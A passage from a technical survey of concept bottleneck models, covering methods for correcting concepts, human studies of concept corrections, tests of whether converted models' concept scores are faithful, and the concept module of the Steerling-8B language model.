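If corrections lower the average loss from 0.9 to 0.6, the intervenability is 0.3. For a bottleneck, the concept scores replace the activations. Intervenability depends on which concepts people correct. A low value isn't always a fault, because correcting concepts that don't help predict the label should have little effect, and a network that already represents the concepts almost perfectly has little to gain from corrections.

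Training a network only to increase this difference could backfire, because the difference also grows when the uncorrected predictions get worse. Laguna and colleagues instead minimise the loss after the edit:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(g(z'), y)\big]$$

For each training example, the method sets a random half of the concepts to their true values, edits the activations to match, and trains the later layers to predict the label from the edited activations. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the activations they produce don't change and the probe remains valid.

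This method falls between retraining and conversion. Like a conversion, it keeps the backbone frozen and can use a small set of concept labels, but it adds no concept layer and adjusts the network's own later layers instead of replacing them. In one chest x-ray experiment, the validation set had about 70,000 concept labels (about 5,400 images with 13 concepts each), compared with about 560,000 for a bottleneck trained on the full training set. On synthetic data, corrections still helped noticeably when the validation set had only 50 examples.

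### Synthetic data and photographs

The table shows the models' AUROC for predicting the concepts and then the task label, before any corrections. The trained bottleneck used joint training. MIMIC-CXR is a collection of chest x-rays from a Boston hospital.

| Dataset | Untouched network | Fine-tuned network | Trained bottleneck | Converted bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.716 / 0.686 | 0.716 / 0.695 | 0.837 / 0.713 | 0.714 / 0.707 |
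| AwA2 | 0.991 / 0.996 | 0.991 / 0.996 | 0.993 / 0.988 | 0.992 / 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.713 / 0.879 | 0.713 / 0.873 | – | 0.675 / 0.888 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.743 / 0.789 | 0.744 / 0.808 | 0.744 / 0.765 | 0.707 / 0.801 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed task performance on the first three datasets. On the synthetic data, task results varied more between runs than between models.

Laguna and colleagues plot the effects of corrections but don't tabulate them. On synthetic data where the label depended only on the 30 listed concepts, corrections improved the untouched network but helped the trained bottleneck much more. Fine-tuning brought the network to about the same level as the bottleneck, and the converted model was slightly behind.

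In a second version of the data, 90 unlisted concepts also affected the label. The ordinary network then did better than the trained bottleneck, as expected when the concept list omits most of what affects the label. Fine-tuning made corrections to the ordinary network more effective and preserved its lead. Corrections made the converted model worse, and Laguna and colleagues suggest that leakage may be the cause.

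On AwA2, the fine-tuned network did better than the bottlenecks after corrections. On CUB, the trained bottleneck did very well. Before corrections, the fine-tuned network and the converted model were both visibly less accurate than the untouched network.

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the backbone came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that was too large for the researchers to retrain as a bottleneck. Fine-tuning the later layers took at most an hour. Corrections helped, especially after fine-tuning, but the "true" concept values came from CLIP, so the experiment shows that the network can use information from CLIP. A person's corrections might help less.

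### The claim about chest x-rays

Laguna and colleagues say that fine-tuned networks are more intervenable than concept bottlenecks on chest x-rays from MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert. The task was to predict whether a radiologist's report recorded any finding, and most of the 13 concepts were individual findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture.

Corrections helped the networks only after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned networks did better than the trained bottlenecks. In the converted models, corrections helped slightly, had no effect or did harm, even with a residual.

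But the fine-tuned network had two advantages over the trained bottleneck. Its AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was already higher before any corrections (0.808 against 0.765), and it had been trained on partly corrected examples. Laguna and colleagues found that joint, sequential and independent training gave similar results on MIMIC-CXR, but none of these methods trains the head on a mixture of predicted and corrected concepts. A fairer comparison would give the trained and converted bottlenecks this kind of training too.

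The task is also an odd test of corrections, because a doctor who confirms pneumonia already knows that there is a finding. The experiment therefore reveals little about the case that motivated the method, in which the doctor doesn't know how a concept should change the answer.

A strong response to corrections doesn't show that the fine-tuned network uses the concepts in its ordinary predictions. During fine-tuning, the edited activations carry information about the true concepts and may differ greatly from ordinary activations. The later layers could learn to use this information when it is present and rely on something else when it isn't. An auditor therefore couldn't treat the probe's concept scores as an explanation of the network's predictions.

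### Updating related concepts

In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting one concept doesn't change the others. If a birdwatcher marks the wings as white, the model's score for a white belly stays the same, although the two often occur together. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that revises the remaining concepts after each correction but can't overwrite anything the person has entered.

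This realignment module can be trained with the rest of the model frozen. Training simulates a series of corrections on labelled images and, after each one, penalises the module for errors in its revised concept scores. The next question is about the concept whose revised probability is closest to 50%, which avoids questions that earlier answers have nearly settled.

On CUB, where each correction covered a group of related attributes, a sequentially trained bottleneck reached its maximum accuracy of 93.9% after about 16 corrections with the module and about 24 without it. On AwA2, it reached 98% accuracy after 12 corrections with the module and 19 without it. The module improved the concept scores more than the accuracy. Reducing the concept loss on AwA2 to a tenth of its original value took about 16 corrections with the module and more than 60 without it.

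Both datasets take their concept labels from species lists. This suits the method unusually well, because a few answers can nearly identify the animal and the module can then fill in the rest of its list. In CelebA, each photograph has its own labels, and the module reduced the concept loss, totalled over the series of corrections, by only 4% for the sequential bottleneck, compared with 73% on AwA2. For a joint bottleneck, whose concept scores were much worse to begin with, it reduced the loss by 42%. Singhi and colleagues attribute the smaller overall gain on CelebA to noisy labels and to its concepts, of which they used only eight.

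Relying on typical combinations could also cause mistakes with unusual birds. If a birdwatcher corrects the wing color of a white-bellied black tern to black, the module may change the belly color to black too.

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent the relationships between concepts explicitly. They take a trained bottleneck and add a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the concepts' raw scores vary together. The existing scores *μ* serve as the means of a multivariate normal distribution. When a person sets the scores of a group of concepts *S* to *η′*, the expected scores of the remaining concepts *R* become

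$$\bar\mu_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S)$$

Suppose a model gives "black wings" a raw score of −1 and "black belly" a raw score of −0.5, or a probability of 38%. Each score has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. If a birdwatcher confirms the black wings, their score is set to 3, an increase of 4. The belly's score then rises by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, to 1.9, or a probability of 87%.

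The table compares four models on CUB. The third column gives the area under the curve of task accuracy as people correct more concepts, where 1 means perfect accuracy throughout. The times for the added modules exclude the two hours spent training the original bottleneck.

| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Area under the curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 2.0 hours |
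| Covariance trained with the whole model | 65.5% | 0.967 | 2.3 hours |
| Covariance added afterwards | 68.4% | 0.968 | 12 minutes |
| Covariance added afterwards, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 3.9 hours |

The 12-minute version improves results in little time. Training with corrections adds little further improvement and takes longer than training a new model from scratch. It can even make results worse. When the researchers corrected concepts in random order instead of starting with the most uncertain ones, the version trained with corrections had an area of about 0.885, compared with 0.893 for the ordinary bottleneck.

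The 12-minute version also improved more slowly over the first few corrections than the model trained with its covariance from the start, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that people would probably make only a few corrections in practice. The 12-minute version's lead in accuracy before corrections disappeared when both models predicted a separate covariance matrix for each image.

Adding the covariance afterwards has the advantage that users can switch it off and get exactly the original model's predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues think this could help in medicine, where a regulator may already have approved the original. They acknowledge that their study's main limitation is that it tested only one dataset. Because that dataset is CUB, the covariance may also partly reflect the species lists.

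Both add-ons need concept labels and an existing concept layer, so they reduce the number of corrections people must make but not the work of building the model.

### Whether people benefit

In all these experiments, the researchers simulated the person making corrections by inserting recorded concept values. Bogani and colleagues tested real people in two studies, one with 363 participants who classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and one with 342 who distinguished two species of sparrow. Each model had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Both models had a frozen encoder, a linear classifier for each concept and a linear task head, so they resembled Yuksekgonul and colleagues' conversion more than a bottleneck trained end to end.

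Each participant classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of support. The table shows how often their final answers were right.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts they could correct | 83% | 83% |

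Seeing the concepts significantly improved accuracy over no support in both studies. But neither version with concepts was significantly better overall than showing the label alone, so much of the benefit may come from having any prediction to consult. Concepts did help with the emails that the model got wrong. People who could see but not change the concepts were right on 68% of these emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

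Bogani and colleagues also conclude that bottlenecks can improve on support without concepts, especially when people interact with them. The overall advantage depends on leaving out the 30 of 86 people in the sparrow study who never corrected a concept. The others were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for the label alone, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.049). Leaving people out in this way breaks the random assignment, since those who choose to correct concepts may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, so motivation probably can't explain the whole effect. That argument is reasonable, but careful people might gain more from studying a bird's plumage than from deciding whether an email conveys time pressure.

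Participants corrected far fewer mistakes than the simulations assume. They changed 33% of the wrong concept values for sparrows and 22% for emails. They also changed 5% of the correct values for sparrows and 9% for emails. For sparrows, participants were right on 88% of the items where they made a change and 79% of the others, but for emails there was no significant difference.

Correcting concepts may also have made people slightly more sceptical of the model. Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who made corrections gave lower ratings on one of eight questions, about whether the system could do better than a novice. This may be a reasonable response to seeing the model's mistakes.

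Bogani and colleagues recommend bottlenecks when people find the task difficult and can easily recognise the concepts, but only if they are willing to interact with the model. The sparrow study met the second condition partly because the researchers chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand. A task with more than two classes would usually need more concepts, so people would have more to check.

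## A 2026 test of whether converted bottlenecks measure their named concepts

In the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues checked the concept labels by hand. Most conversions instead use concepts from another dataset or model, and researchers usually judge the result by task accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a converted model can have high task accuracy even when its concept scores have little to do with the concepts they are named for, and they propose ways to test the scores directly.

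### Concept vectors made of random numbers

They first built conversions with meaningless concepts, where each concept vector was a list of random numbers rescaled to length 1. They froze these vectors and trained only a linear head, with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights.

On CIFAR-100, with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of an ordinary output layer. Conversions with concepts from BRODEN, ConceptNet or GPT-3 were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 and CUB. Schmalwasser and colleagues credit Midavaine and colleagues with finding earlier that random concepts can perform well.

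Srivastava and colleagues had proved that the expected error falls to zero once there are as many random vectors as activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that far fewer can be enough if the embeddings fill only part of the space. In the simplest case, the embeddings have *d* activations but all lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions:

1. Each embedding is *a* = *Uz*, where *U* is a fixed matrix and *z* is a list of *m* coordinates.
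2. If the *K* random vectors are the rows of a matrix *P*, the concept scores are *s* = *Pa* = *PUz*.
3. When *K* is at least *m*, the columns of *PU* are linearly independent with probability 1. One can therefore solve for the coordinates, *z* = (*PU*)<sup>†</sup>*s*, where † marks the pseudoinverse.
4. Multiplying *z* by *U* gives back the embedding, and the original output layer *W* can then compute its usual class scores:

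$$W a = W U (PU)^{\dagger} s$$

The matrices in front of *s* multiply out to a single matrix, so a linear head can learn the whole calculation.

Suppose an embedding has three activations and the third is always the sum of the first two, so *m* is 2. The random vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1) turn the embedding (3, 1, 4) into the scores 5 and 7. If the original output layer scores a class by subtracting the second activation from the first, it gets 3 − 1 = 2. The new head computes the same answer by subtracting the first score from the second, 7 − 5 = 2, and this works for every such embedding. Naming the two scores "striped" and "yellow" would not change the answer.

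Real embeddings don't lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, so the recovery is gradual. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a linear decoder to rebuild the embeddings from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as they added vectors.

They also consider embeddings on a curved surface with *m* dimensions. A known theorem says that random vectors approximately preserve all distances on the surface if their number is of the order of

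$$K = O\!\left(\frac{m \,\log\!\big(dVR\,\tau^{-1}\epsilon^{-1}\big)\,\log(p^{-1})}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

Here *V* is the surface's volume, *R* describes how evenly points can cover it, 1/*τ* limits its curvature, *ε* is the permitted distortion and *p* is the probability of failure. *K* grows in proportion to *m* but only with the logarithm of *d*. However, allowing 10% distortion means dividing by 0.01, which could make *K* larger than *d*. Undoing the projection on a curved surface may also require a nonlinear head, but the heads in these experiments were linear. The argument for a flat subspace therefore explains the results better.

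The comparison matches the number of concepts but not the number of weights per class. Rebuilding an embedding from random scores generally takes many weights. When Srivastava and colleagues limited classifiers to an average of five weights per class, those using label-free concepts were far more accurate on CIFAR-100 than those using random ones. Such an advantage can go undetected when the head has many weights.

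### Defining a faithful projection

Since accuracy can't settle the matter, Schmalwasser and colleagues define what the projection should do without referring to the head. A projection *π<sub>θ</sub>* is faithful if its parameters *θ* minimise the expected concept error on the task's own data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[L(\pi_\theta(f(x)),\, c)\big]$$

*P*<sub>task</sub> is the distribution of the task's images *x* and their true concepts *c*. Strictly, this requires only the best projection available on a given backbone, so if the backbone can't distinguish yellow bellies from white ones, even the best "yellow belly" score will be poor. In practice, Schmalwasser and colleagues also measure whether the scores are right.

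Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, use "faithful" differently, to describe an explanation that represents the model's internal computation. By that standard, an explanation of a converted model's head could be faithful even if all the model's concepts had the wrong names.

Someone with true concept labels for enough of the task's images could fit a faithful projection directly. Conversions usually avoid collecting those labels in one of two ways, and either can make the projection unfaithful.

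### Concept examples from other data

The first way is to learn the concepts from a different set of images, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with BRODEN. "Striped" may mean the same thing in both sets but look different, so a boundary that separates striped fabrics from plain ones may not correctly separate striped fish from plain ones. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the inputs without a change in what the labels mean.

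Schmalwasser and colleagues use a theorem about models that learn on one kind of data and work on another. If *J*<sub>aux</sub> is the concept error on the example images and *J*<sub>task</sub> the error on the task's images, then with high probability

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac12\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda$$

The divergence *d̂* measures how different the two sets of embeddings are. Ω allows for the limited number of images, and λ is the combined error of the best single projection for both sets. To estimate *d̂*, one trains a linear classifier, the discriminator, to tell from an embedding which set an image came from. If it is wrong on a share *ε* of new images,

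$$\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The divergence is 0 when the discriminator can only guess (*ε* = 0.5) and 2 when it is never wrong (*ε* = 0). People can run this check without concept labels for the task's images.

The bound is loose. If the discriminator is wrong 10% of the time, *d̂* is 1.6, so the bound allows the concept error to be 0.8 higher on the task than on the examples, even though the error for yes-or-no concepts can't exceed 1. Schmalwasser and colleagues also treat λ as negligible because the concepts mean the same thing in both sets. But even then, a linear projection may be unable to fit both sets, and a low divergence would not rule this out.

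The better evidence for the discriminator is empirical. Schmalwasser and colleagues paired each of four sets of synthetic images with itself and with the other three, and the divergence correlated at over 0.9 with the actual change in concept error. The correlation was over 0.85 with CUB and BRODEN, but two datasets allow only four pairings, two of which pair a dataset with itself.

The test on birds has other weaknesses. The researchers matched "upperparts" in CUB with "body" in BRODEN, though the two differ. They also took the positive examples from one dataset and the negative ones from the other, to imitate a user who has no labelled examples from the task. A projection fitted this way can learn to tell the datasets apart instead of the concept. This problem may be smaller when both the positive and negative examples come from BRODEN.

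A projection can also fail on its own example images, which is the error in the first term of the bound. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fitted concept vectors to a melanoma classifier using Derm7pt, the dataset from which Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their skin-lesion concepts. With random images as negative examples, the linear classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the concept raised this to between 60% and 75%. Accuracy was 80% to 90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which have no medical meaning. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a different backbone, so their vectors may have been better. Still, a sensible-looking weight on "irregular streaks" is weak evidence that the model detects irregular streaks.

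### Random and systematic errors in surrogate labels

The second way to avoid the expense is to have another model label the task's own images. This removes the shift but introduces the labelling model's mistakes. How much harm these mistakes do depends on whether they follow a pattern the backbone can detect.

For a linear projection trained with squared error or cross-entropy, the gradient for one concept is proportional to the average of (score − label) × embedding. Let *ĉ* be the trained projection's score, *c̃* the surrogate label and *c*\* the true one. Training on surrogate labels ends when the average of (*ĉ* − *c̃*)*f(x)* is zero. At that point, the gradient for the true labels is proportional to

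$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - c^*)f(x)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c - \tilde c)f(x)\big]}_{=\,0} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c^*)f(x)\big]$$

The projection is therefore also the best one for the true labels if the remaining term is zero. That happens if the surrogate labels have no errors, or if the product of the errors and each activation averages to zero.

Suppose the backbone has one activation for water and one for hulls, and the labelling model marks "boat" in every picture that contains water. Of ten photographs, four show boats on water, four show only water and two show neither. The projection can reproduce the surrogate labels perfectly by giving water a weight of 1 and hulls a weight of 0. The four errors are the water-only photographs, where the water activation is 1, so error times activation averages 0.4 over the ten photographs. More photographs of the same kind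 would not help, because the labelling model would keep making the same mistake.

Errors unrelated to the image push the weights in many directions, and over many images they largely cancel. Schmalwasser and colleagues illustrate this by flipping yes-or-no labels at random. These flips don't strictly meet their condition, because a flip can only mark a present concept as absent or an absent one as present, so the errors are correlated with the concept and with any activation that tracks it. If 25% of labels are flipped, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it, and a projection that fits these averages gives those scores instead of 1 and 0. The gap between the scores is narrower, but images with the concept still score higher, and a cut-off of 0.5 still gives the right answer for every image. The boat labeller's errors, in contrast, change what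 the score measures.

The derivation also doesn't apply exactly to label-free conversion, because Oikarinen and colleagues train their projection with a cubed similarity instead of either of these losses.

### Shapes with known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the damage on Elements, a synthetic dataset by Nicolson and colleagues in which every object has a known colour, shape and texture. Each combination of these is its own class, so a network has to represent all the concepts to classify the objects accurately. If a projection fails, the likely cause is therefore how it was fitted, rather than a concept missing from the backbone.

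The backbone was a small convolutional network trained on images of several objects. The new task was to classify images of one object, such as a red striped square. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted projections in eight ways and gave each projection two heads. They trained the first head on the projection's scores, as usual. The second, a true-rule head, applied the known definition of each class to the scores, so it could succeed only if they measured the concepts they were named after. Guessing would give an accuracy of 1 in 36, or 0.028.

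The table gives shares of correct answers, except in the second column. That column gives the average cosine similarity between the fitted concept vectors and reference vectors fitted with true labels on the full task data.

| How the projection learned its concepts | Similarity to reference | Concept accuracy | Trained head | True-rule head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, the task's own images | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
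| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one has it | 0.57 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True labels, out-of-domain images such as abstract patterns | 0.47 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Label-free, labels from CLIP | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Label-free, labels from DINOv3 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
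| VLG-CBM, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained heads were nearly perfect in every case, so task accuracy could not be used to tell the projections apart. With the true rule instead of the trained heads, the score fell to 0.21 for concepts learned from out-of-domain images and to 0.04, hardly better than guessing, for VLG-CBM.

The first row matters most for choosing between training concepts in and adding them afterwards. With true labels on the task's own images, the frozen backbone gave perfect concepts. The failures in the lower rows come from bad labels, used to save labeling effort, and fine-tuning the backbone on those labels would probably not have fixed them. However, this backbone had already learned the concepts, and one trained for an unrelated purpose may not have.

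Label-free conversion did better than its concept accuracy suggests. The true-rule head needs the colour, shape and texture to name the class. If errors in the three are independent, the CLIP version's score of 0.54 means it got each one right about 81% of the time, and the DINOv3 version's 0.78 means about 92%. Label-free scores have no natural cut-off between present and absent, which could explain why the yes-or-no accuracy was only 0.56 and 0.58.

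Concept accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. With four colours, three shapes and three textures, for example, there would be 36 classes, and each image would have three of the ten concepts. A projection that marked every concept absent would then be right 70% of the time. Something like this may have happened in the second row. The projection there learned "red" from images full of red objects, so a single red object may have scored below the cut-off. The true-rule head still scored 0.99, presumably because red remained the highest-scoring colour.

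The true-rule test therefore also partly measures whether the scores are on comparable scales. If every image scored higher on "blue" than on "red", the head would call red squares blue even if each score ranked the images correctly. Refitting each concept's scale on a few labelled images would show how much of VLG-CBM's failure comes from mismatched scales.

Similarity to the reference vectors is the least useful measure here. It was 0.02 both for the projection with random label noise, which was nearly perfect, and for VLG-CBM, which was nearly useless with the true rule. Different vectors can evidently give the same answers on the task's images.

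Schmalwasser and colleagues also suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the backbone's activations. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. The three rank in the opposite order on true-rule scores, which gives little reason to rely on the criterion. The test isn't clean, though, because the differences in correlation are tiny and VLG-CBM trains its projection differently from the label-free models. Calculating the correlation also requires true concept labels, which can be used to measure concept accuracy directly.

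### How far the result reaches

Geometric shapes on a white background are hard for models trained on natural photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO rarely detected most of the concepts, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. Debole and colleagues had already found that it labelled birds far better than synthetic scenes. The score of 0.04 shows that VLG-CBM can fail badly even when its accuracy is perfect, but it is probably a poor estimate of how VLG-CBM does on photographs.

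There is less evidence for real images. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared surrogate labels with human ones for 50 of CUB's concepts, and all three labelling models made errors that had a statistically significant correlation with the activations. But with thousands of photographs, even a very small correlation can be significant. CUB's labels are also noisy, so some of the apparent errors may be the annotators'. The researchers did not report a true-rule test on birds.

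De Santis and colleagues had already used nonsense names to show that VLG-CBM can be accurate on photographs without meaningful concepts, but the labels in that test depended on the image's true class. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe giving the detector the whole list for every image, so the failure on shapes probably has a different cause.

They also did not test a network whose concepts had been trained into the backbone. The closest comparison is Koh and colleagues' independently trained bird model, whose head learned from true concepts and so resembles a true-rule head. It was only about four points less accurate than the joint model. That gap is far smaller than the collapse on Elements, but the species lists make CUB an easy test. A joint bottleneck could do worse because its training rewards leakage, and it would be simple to test one on Elements with the true rule.

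### Faithful scores can still leak

Leakage can occur even when every score is right, so it is a separate problem from an unfaithful projection, which gives wrong scores. A score of pure noise leaks nothing but is useless as a measure of its concept.

On Elements, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the projection trained on the task's own images made no concept errors, yet an existing leakage measure gave 0.56 for its trained head. The projection trained on out-of-domain images had much worse concepts but a lower leakage score of 0.41. For the true-rule head, the measure is zero by definition, however wrong the concepts are, because that head isn't fitted to the concept scores and so can't exploit information hidden in them.

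Reducing leakage therefore doesn't ensure that scores match their names, and even when they do, a trained head can use information other than the named concepts. Both problems could interfere with correcting a converted model's concepts by hand. The trained head for the out-of-domain concepts classified every shape correctly from scores that often didn't match their names. If someone replaced the "striped" score with its true value, the new number might not mean what that score had meant during training. Schmalwasser and colleagues did not test such corrections.

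## Generative models: concept layers trained in and concept layers attached

Most of the concept layers described so far belong to models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A language model has to continue text on any subject, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its concept layer needs thousands of concepts and a vast amount of labeled text.

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, trained such a layer into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Guide Labs announced the model in *Steerling-8B* in February 2026, and the full technical account, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, followed in August. All measurements of Steerling-8B below are the developer's own.

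Steerling-8B's design builds on concept bottleneck generative models, which Ismail and others introduced in 2024. No fixed list of concepts can describe everything in an image or a text, so those models have a second, unlabelled channel for what the named concepts leave out. A loss term pushes the representations in the two channels towards being orthogonal. Researchers have since used the approach for protein sequences and single-cell data, with far fewer concepts than Steerling-8B has.

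### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

Nobody could label that much text by hand, so Madsen and colleagues built a pipeline called Atlas to produce surrogate labels:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 to 256 tokens. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight language model, gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "fishing techniques". This produced about 14 million different tags.
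2. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, removed about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral name the others and merged near-duplicates. With some extra labels for tone, demographic references and alignment, the list came to 33,732 concepts.
3. They trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the chunks to predict the concepts, then ran it over the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

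Mistral also rated the labels, from 1 for an absent concept to 5 for a central one. The smaller model's labels averaged 2.94, against 3.50 for the concepts derived directly from the tags. Madsen and colleagues count a 2 as a success, although their instructions to Mistral define it as a minimal connection or a surface-level mention. Mistral had also written the tags and the concept names, so its ratings may repeat its earlier mistakes. People who rated small matched samples gave scores about 0.4 higher, which is somewhat reassuring.

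The researchers also tested whether the concept names make sense to people. They first showed annotators only the words that occur unusually often with a concept. In 55% of responses, annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent or noisy. In a second round with 34 concepts, people rated possible names without knowing who had written them. Names written by Mistral averaged 3.98 out of 5, those written by other people averaged 3.50, and the names of neighbouring concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

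Mistral's names therefore seem to describe the clusters well. But the study didn't test whether individual chunks were labelled correctly, so it couldn't have detected systematic labelling errors like those that ruined some of Schmalwasser and colleagues' projections.

### Splitting the hidden state into three parts

For each position in the text, a language model computes a vector called the hidden state, *h*, and a linear output layer turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept module between the two. One small network computes an activation *k<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 known concepts, and another computes an activation *u<sub>j</sub>* for each of 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model discovers during training. Each concept also has a learned vector, *K<sub>i</sub>* or *U<sub>j</sub>*. The module rewrites the hidden state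 as

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\hat k} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\hat u} + \varepsilon$$

where the residual *ε* is whatever the concepts leave over. If *W<sub>y</sub>* holds the output layer's weights for token *y*, known concept *i* contributes *k<sub>i</sub>* *K<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*W<sub>y</sub>* to that token's score.

Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1.5) and the token "tenant" has output weights of (1, 2), which gives it a score of 2 + 3 = 5. The known concept "tenancy law" has an activation of 0.5 and the vector (2, 0), so it contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1. An unknown concept with an activation of 1 and the vector (0, 1) contributes 2. The residual is (1, 0.5), which contributes the remaining 2.

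The contributions would add up to the exact score with any concept vectors, even random ones, because the residual is defined as the hidden state minus the other two parts. With all three parts, the output layer receives the original hidden state unchanged, so the module is not strictly a bottleneck. It resembles Yuksekgonul and colleagues' conversion with a residual, except that the backbone was trained alongside the concepts and could adapt to them.

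Editing a concept works only if the residual keeps its old value. If the software recomputed the residual after someone set "tenancy law" to zero, the residual would contain exactly what the edit had removed.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design that fed only the two concept sums to the output layer. Madsen and colleagues tested this design with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone and decided to keep the residual. Without it, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing.

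### Four losses and a schedule

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next one. Leaving out constant factors, its training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{concept}} + \lVert \hat u - (h - \hat k^{*})\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{Cov}(\hat k, \hat u)\rVert_F^2$$

*L*<sub>LM</sub> is the error in filling in the masked tokens, and *L*<sub>concept</sub> compares the known concepts with the Atlas labels. The third term trains the unknown concepts to rebuild the part of the hidden state that the labelled concepts, *k̂*\*, don't account for, which shrinks the residual. The fourth penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts so that they don't represent the same thing. However, uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, as Mahinpei and colleagues showed with concept whitening.

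An Atlas label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that concept *c* occurs at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

$$P_c = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

Three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Ismail and colleagues describe a missing label as "unknown" rather than negative, but the loss formula treats it as negative. If Atlas regularly misses a concept, the module learns to miss it too.

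To limit leakage, training replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones before they reached the output layer, as Koh and colleagues do in independent training. It did this every time early in pretraining and half the time later. In a smaller test model, letting the replacement rate fall to zero left benchmark accuracy unchanged, but the concept vectors matched their names much less well (about 2.6 instead of 3.7 on a five-point scale).

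The final 150 billion training tokens did reduce the share to zero, because no labels are available when people use the model. This gives the language-modelling loss more opportunity to push extra information into the known concepts. The rating for how well vectors match their names did not fall this time (3.77, compared with 3.73 before), but it doesn't measure leakage.

### How much of a prediction comes from named concepts

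Guide Labs states that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues report 87.6% for the finished base model and 89.3% after they fine-tuned it to follow instructions. If the known concepts contribute *A* to a token's score, the unknown concepts *B* and the residual *R*, these figures are averages over many predictions of the share

$$\frac{|A| + |B|}{|A| + |B| + |R|}$$

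In the "tenant" example, this gives (1 + 2)/5, or 60%, but the named concept accounts for only 20%. The published figures also combine known and unknown concepts, so they don't show what share of a prediction comes from named ones. Three quarters of the model's concepts are unknown.

The formula can also overstate the concepts' influence because it ignores signs. If the known concepts contribute 10, the unknown ones −10 and the residual 2, the share is 91%, even though the first two cancel out and the residual alone determines the score. A contribution that raises every token's score equally also counts towards the share, even though it doesn't affect which token the model produces.

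Removing the residual from the finished model is a better test. Guide Labs found that this had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. Steerling-8B may have learned to work without the residual because it was randomly dropped some of the time during training. That could explain why the effect was small, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a residual showed a large loss. The test removes only the residual, so it doesn't separate the named concepts from the unknown ones.

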